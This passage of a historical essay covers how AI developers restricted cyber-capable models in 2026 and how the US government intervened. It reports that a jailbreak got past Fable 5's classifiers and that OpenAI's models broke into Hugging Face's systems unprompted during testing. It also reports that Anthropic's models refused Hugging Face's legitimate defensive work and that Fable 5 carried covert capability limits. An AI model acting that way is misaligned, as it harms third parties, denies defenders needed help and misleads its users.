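That judgment could change quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered strong enough. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly finished when it made the 2 June statement. But unlike software vendors, who know when Project Zero's 90-day deadline ends, outsiders had no date or published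 test by which to tell whether Anthropic had met its standard or relaxed it.

The public and the defenders received the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5, the defenders' version, has fewer such safeguards. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with the flaw being published, but Anthropic has kept the less restricted version private through several releases. It still limits the model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

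Those organisations apply through verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. In October Anthropic divided the security programme into three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Disclosure never required this kind of supervision, because a bug report covers one flaw in the vendor's own product, while a Glasswing partner receives a tool that could search anyone's software.

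The head start was also short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. On 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. OpenAI restricted that model too, but Anthropic could not have counted on this in April.

### The executive order and the export controls

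The US government became more closely involved in June. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and may choose those partners with officials. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

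A draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives had objected that this would slow their releases. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that Trump put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from the investor David Sacks and technology executives.

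Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The next day, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports, Amodei argued that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". Two days after that, the government applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

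The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws that its classifiers should have stopped it from discussing. Anthropic repeated the test on weaker models already in public use, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws.

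Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity believed the government's action had a factual basis. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* presents the case for the government. Anthropic had itself decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous to publish. If people could easily get past the safeguards, the public would in effect have that version.

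This is a good argument for testing safeguards strictly, but it applies only if the jailbreak unlocks the dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the Amazon method unlocked only routine defensive work, and that researchers at the government's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the public evidence mostly supports its account, since officials published none of their own.

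Officials may have had another motive for the export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had refused the Department of War full access to its models, objecting to language that would have allowed their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". No known document connects that dispute with the export controls, which the Commerce Department issued.

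On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

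The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The Dutch government had applied similar powers to Fouchier's bird-flu paper in 2012. The American order was more disruptive because it recalled a product people were already using.

### A preview at the government's request

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans before the launch and was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at officials' request. It believed the model did not reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. It still wanted a phased release because some uncertainty remained, but said it believed in broad access and planned to provide it within weeks.

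Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes users "selected by the U.S. government". OpenAI would have had much more control if it only informed officials of its choices than if they supplied the names.

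OpenAI complained that such a process kept the best tools from users and defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a broad release. This reason is credible because OpenAI could have claimed caution, a more flattering motive, but instead admitted that it was doing what the government wanted.

### Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to attack it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 7 August, after new tests of a model called Astra, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability. OpenAI had defined this level in its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules first published in December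 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that those rules required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited this kind of work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

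Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own training, so OpenAI also relied on separate monitoring systems. This let OpenAI sell Astra to the public while restricting one use of it, whereas in 2019 it had withheld the largest GPT-2 altogether, though that model was far less dangerous.

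OpenAI said it took precautions because criminals might use Astra and because Astra might attack somebody on its own. The second concern is closer to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* than anything in the GPT-2 announcement was, but it could have come from OpenAI's own experience, since its models had attacked somebody on their own six weeks earlier.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. The company also regarded sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it had a commercial reason to offer trusted access in addition to caution.

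Such limits can hurt the people they are meant to help. While Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's models, it asked Anthropic's models for help, and they refused because the work looked like hacking. Hugging Face said this forced it to use an open Chinese model instead. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate defensive work.

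In July, Google had restricted a more specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs flaws, to governments and trusted partners. Two of Google's security leaders told Quartz (2026) that this would give defenders "a head start". TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* notes that Google published neither its criteria for choosing partners nor a date for general release.

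On 30 September Google went further and withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful general model, from the public for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision. Google had also held back its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 and 2022, until competition from ChatGPT made waiting too risky. By the time it withheld Argon, its two main rivals had already restricted models of their own, so waiting was less risky than it would have been a year earlier. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of Google's motives.

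### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he wrote that the company's classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Johnson reports a six-week delay for the latest model. Amodei said it could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Versions already on sale stayed available.

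The pause is the clearest case that year of a company giving something up. Amodei called such delays costly, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, a time when investors would normally want to see new products. Investors might also value a reputation for safety, but delaying a launch is an expensive way to earn one. No one has disclosed a government order requiring the pause.

Amodei said he wanted to show "by example" that responsible practices were possible and to use market-like forces to spread them. OpenAI had much the same aim with GPT-2 in 2019, but by 2026 Anthropic could also demonstrate a danger.

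### Voluntary, requested and ordered restraint

Neither Oxford's influence nor any of the rival explanations accounts well for the June cases. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the law required it to, and said at the time that it disagreed. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol because officials asked. State pressure is a separate explanation. If it is right, companies will restrict a model when an official wants them to, whatever they themselves think of the danger.

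It doesn't explain the Mythos decision in April. Anthropic had discussed the model with officials by then but mentioned no request to withhold it, and the executive order was two months away. Influence seems to have run mostly in the other direction. The Associated Press reported that officials had grown increasingly concerned since Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Together with the dates, this suggests a chain:

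Anthropic withholds Mythos → officials take alarm → executive order and export controls → request to OpenAI

If this causal chain is right, Anthropic's voluntary restraint helped lead officials to restrain OpenAI. But OpenAI's own models were improving so fast that officials would probably have become worried by the summer anyway, so Anthropic may only have hastened their intervention.

The line between a request and a command is also unclear. OpenAI received its request while the government was still blocking its main rival's best product, which must have made refusal look risky. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought the voluntary scheme might be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that declined would risk official scrutiny and damage to its reputation. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary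 scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by King & Spalding, said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI wrote the relevant rules in 2023, long before this pressure, and they called for stronger safeguards at the Critical level. After June, OpenAI also had good reason to expect officials to object to a careless release. Either reason alone might have led to the same decision.

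Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing company by company who could use new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic agreed with her about the process but called for a law that would let officials block unsafe models under transparent and fair rules. The Internet Governance Project (2026) was more worried about the growing ties between AI developers and American security agencies, which it called potentially troublesome. Those ties also make motives harder to study, because much of the evidence is now classified or confidential.

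### Marketing and favoured partners

Some critics thought Anthropic was advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the Mythos launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, because both companies promoted fears about a model that almost nobody could try.

The charge of publicity-seeking is weaker than it was in 2019. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was building tools to misuse GPT-2, whereas software makers have repaired flaws that Mythos found. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. These results show that Anthropic had a reason to withhold the model apart from publicity, but an accurate warning can still be good advertising, and Anthropic may have wanted that too.

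Another complaint is that trusted access favours large companies. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, asked who governs a coalition whose members all compete commercially. A partner can find flaws in its own software sooner and more cheaply than a rival outside the group, and an approved customer can build products on a model that others cannot buy.

Anthropic answers that it chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. For most of the partners added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small company that runs Windows or Linux benefits when the makers of those systems repair them, even if it never uses Mythos. Anthropic also gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, which a firm interested only in its own advantage would be unlikely to do. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such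 projects, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access eventually.

This is a better argument for starting with large partners than for letting Anthropic choose them. OpenAI's defence is weaker because the company described its testers only by their responsibilities and did not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the right ones. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident in the safeguards.

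Restrictions can also be secret. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that in June the company removed hidden limits on what the model could do, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers cannot object to limits they don't know about. Historians may miss them too, because they mostly learn about release restraint from companies that announce it.

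### What the announcements do not cite

The announcements of Glasswing, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra do not mention FHI, Bostrom, information hazards or the unilateralist's curse. They do not mention GPT-2 either, even in OpenAI's case; a critic made that comparison. Anthropic cited the software industry's 90-day convention and a 2016 hacking contest run by DARPA, and OpenAI cited its own framework.

The lack of a citation to FHI is very weak evidence against its influence, because companies announcing products seldom explain where their ideas came from. To use invented figures, suppose a company had a 5 per cent chance of citing FHI if FHI had influenced its decision, and a 1 per cent chance if not. A historian who began with a 30 per cent probability of influence would lower it to about 29 per cent on finding no citation. Finding none in the same companies' other announcements would add little,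 since the same few people probably approve them all.

The references to computer security are better evidence, because Anthropic followed the field's practice as well as using its vocabulary. It reported flaws privately, set time limits and published details after the flaws were fixed. The security tradition supplied a ready procedure, but anyone with a machine that finds software flaws would soon think of telling the people who can fix them.

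Amodei had certainly come across the idea of trusted access through his work with Oxford, since he helped write the 2018 report that raised it. But the report's precedent came from computer security, so FHI at most passed the idea on. By 2026 Amodei could have learned it from any of Glasswing's security partners.
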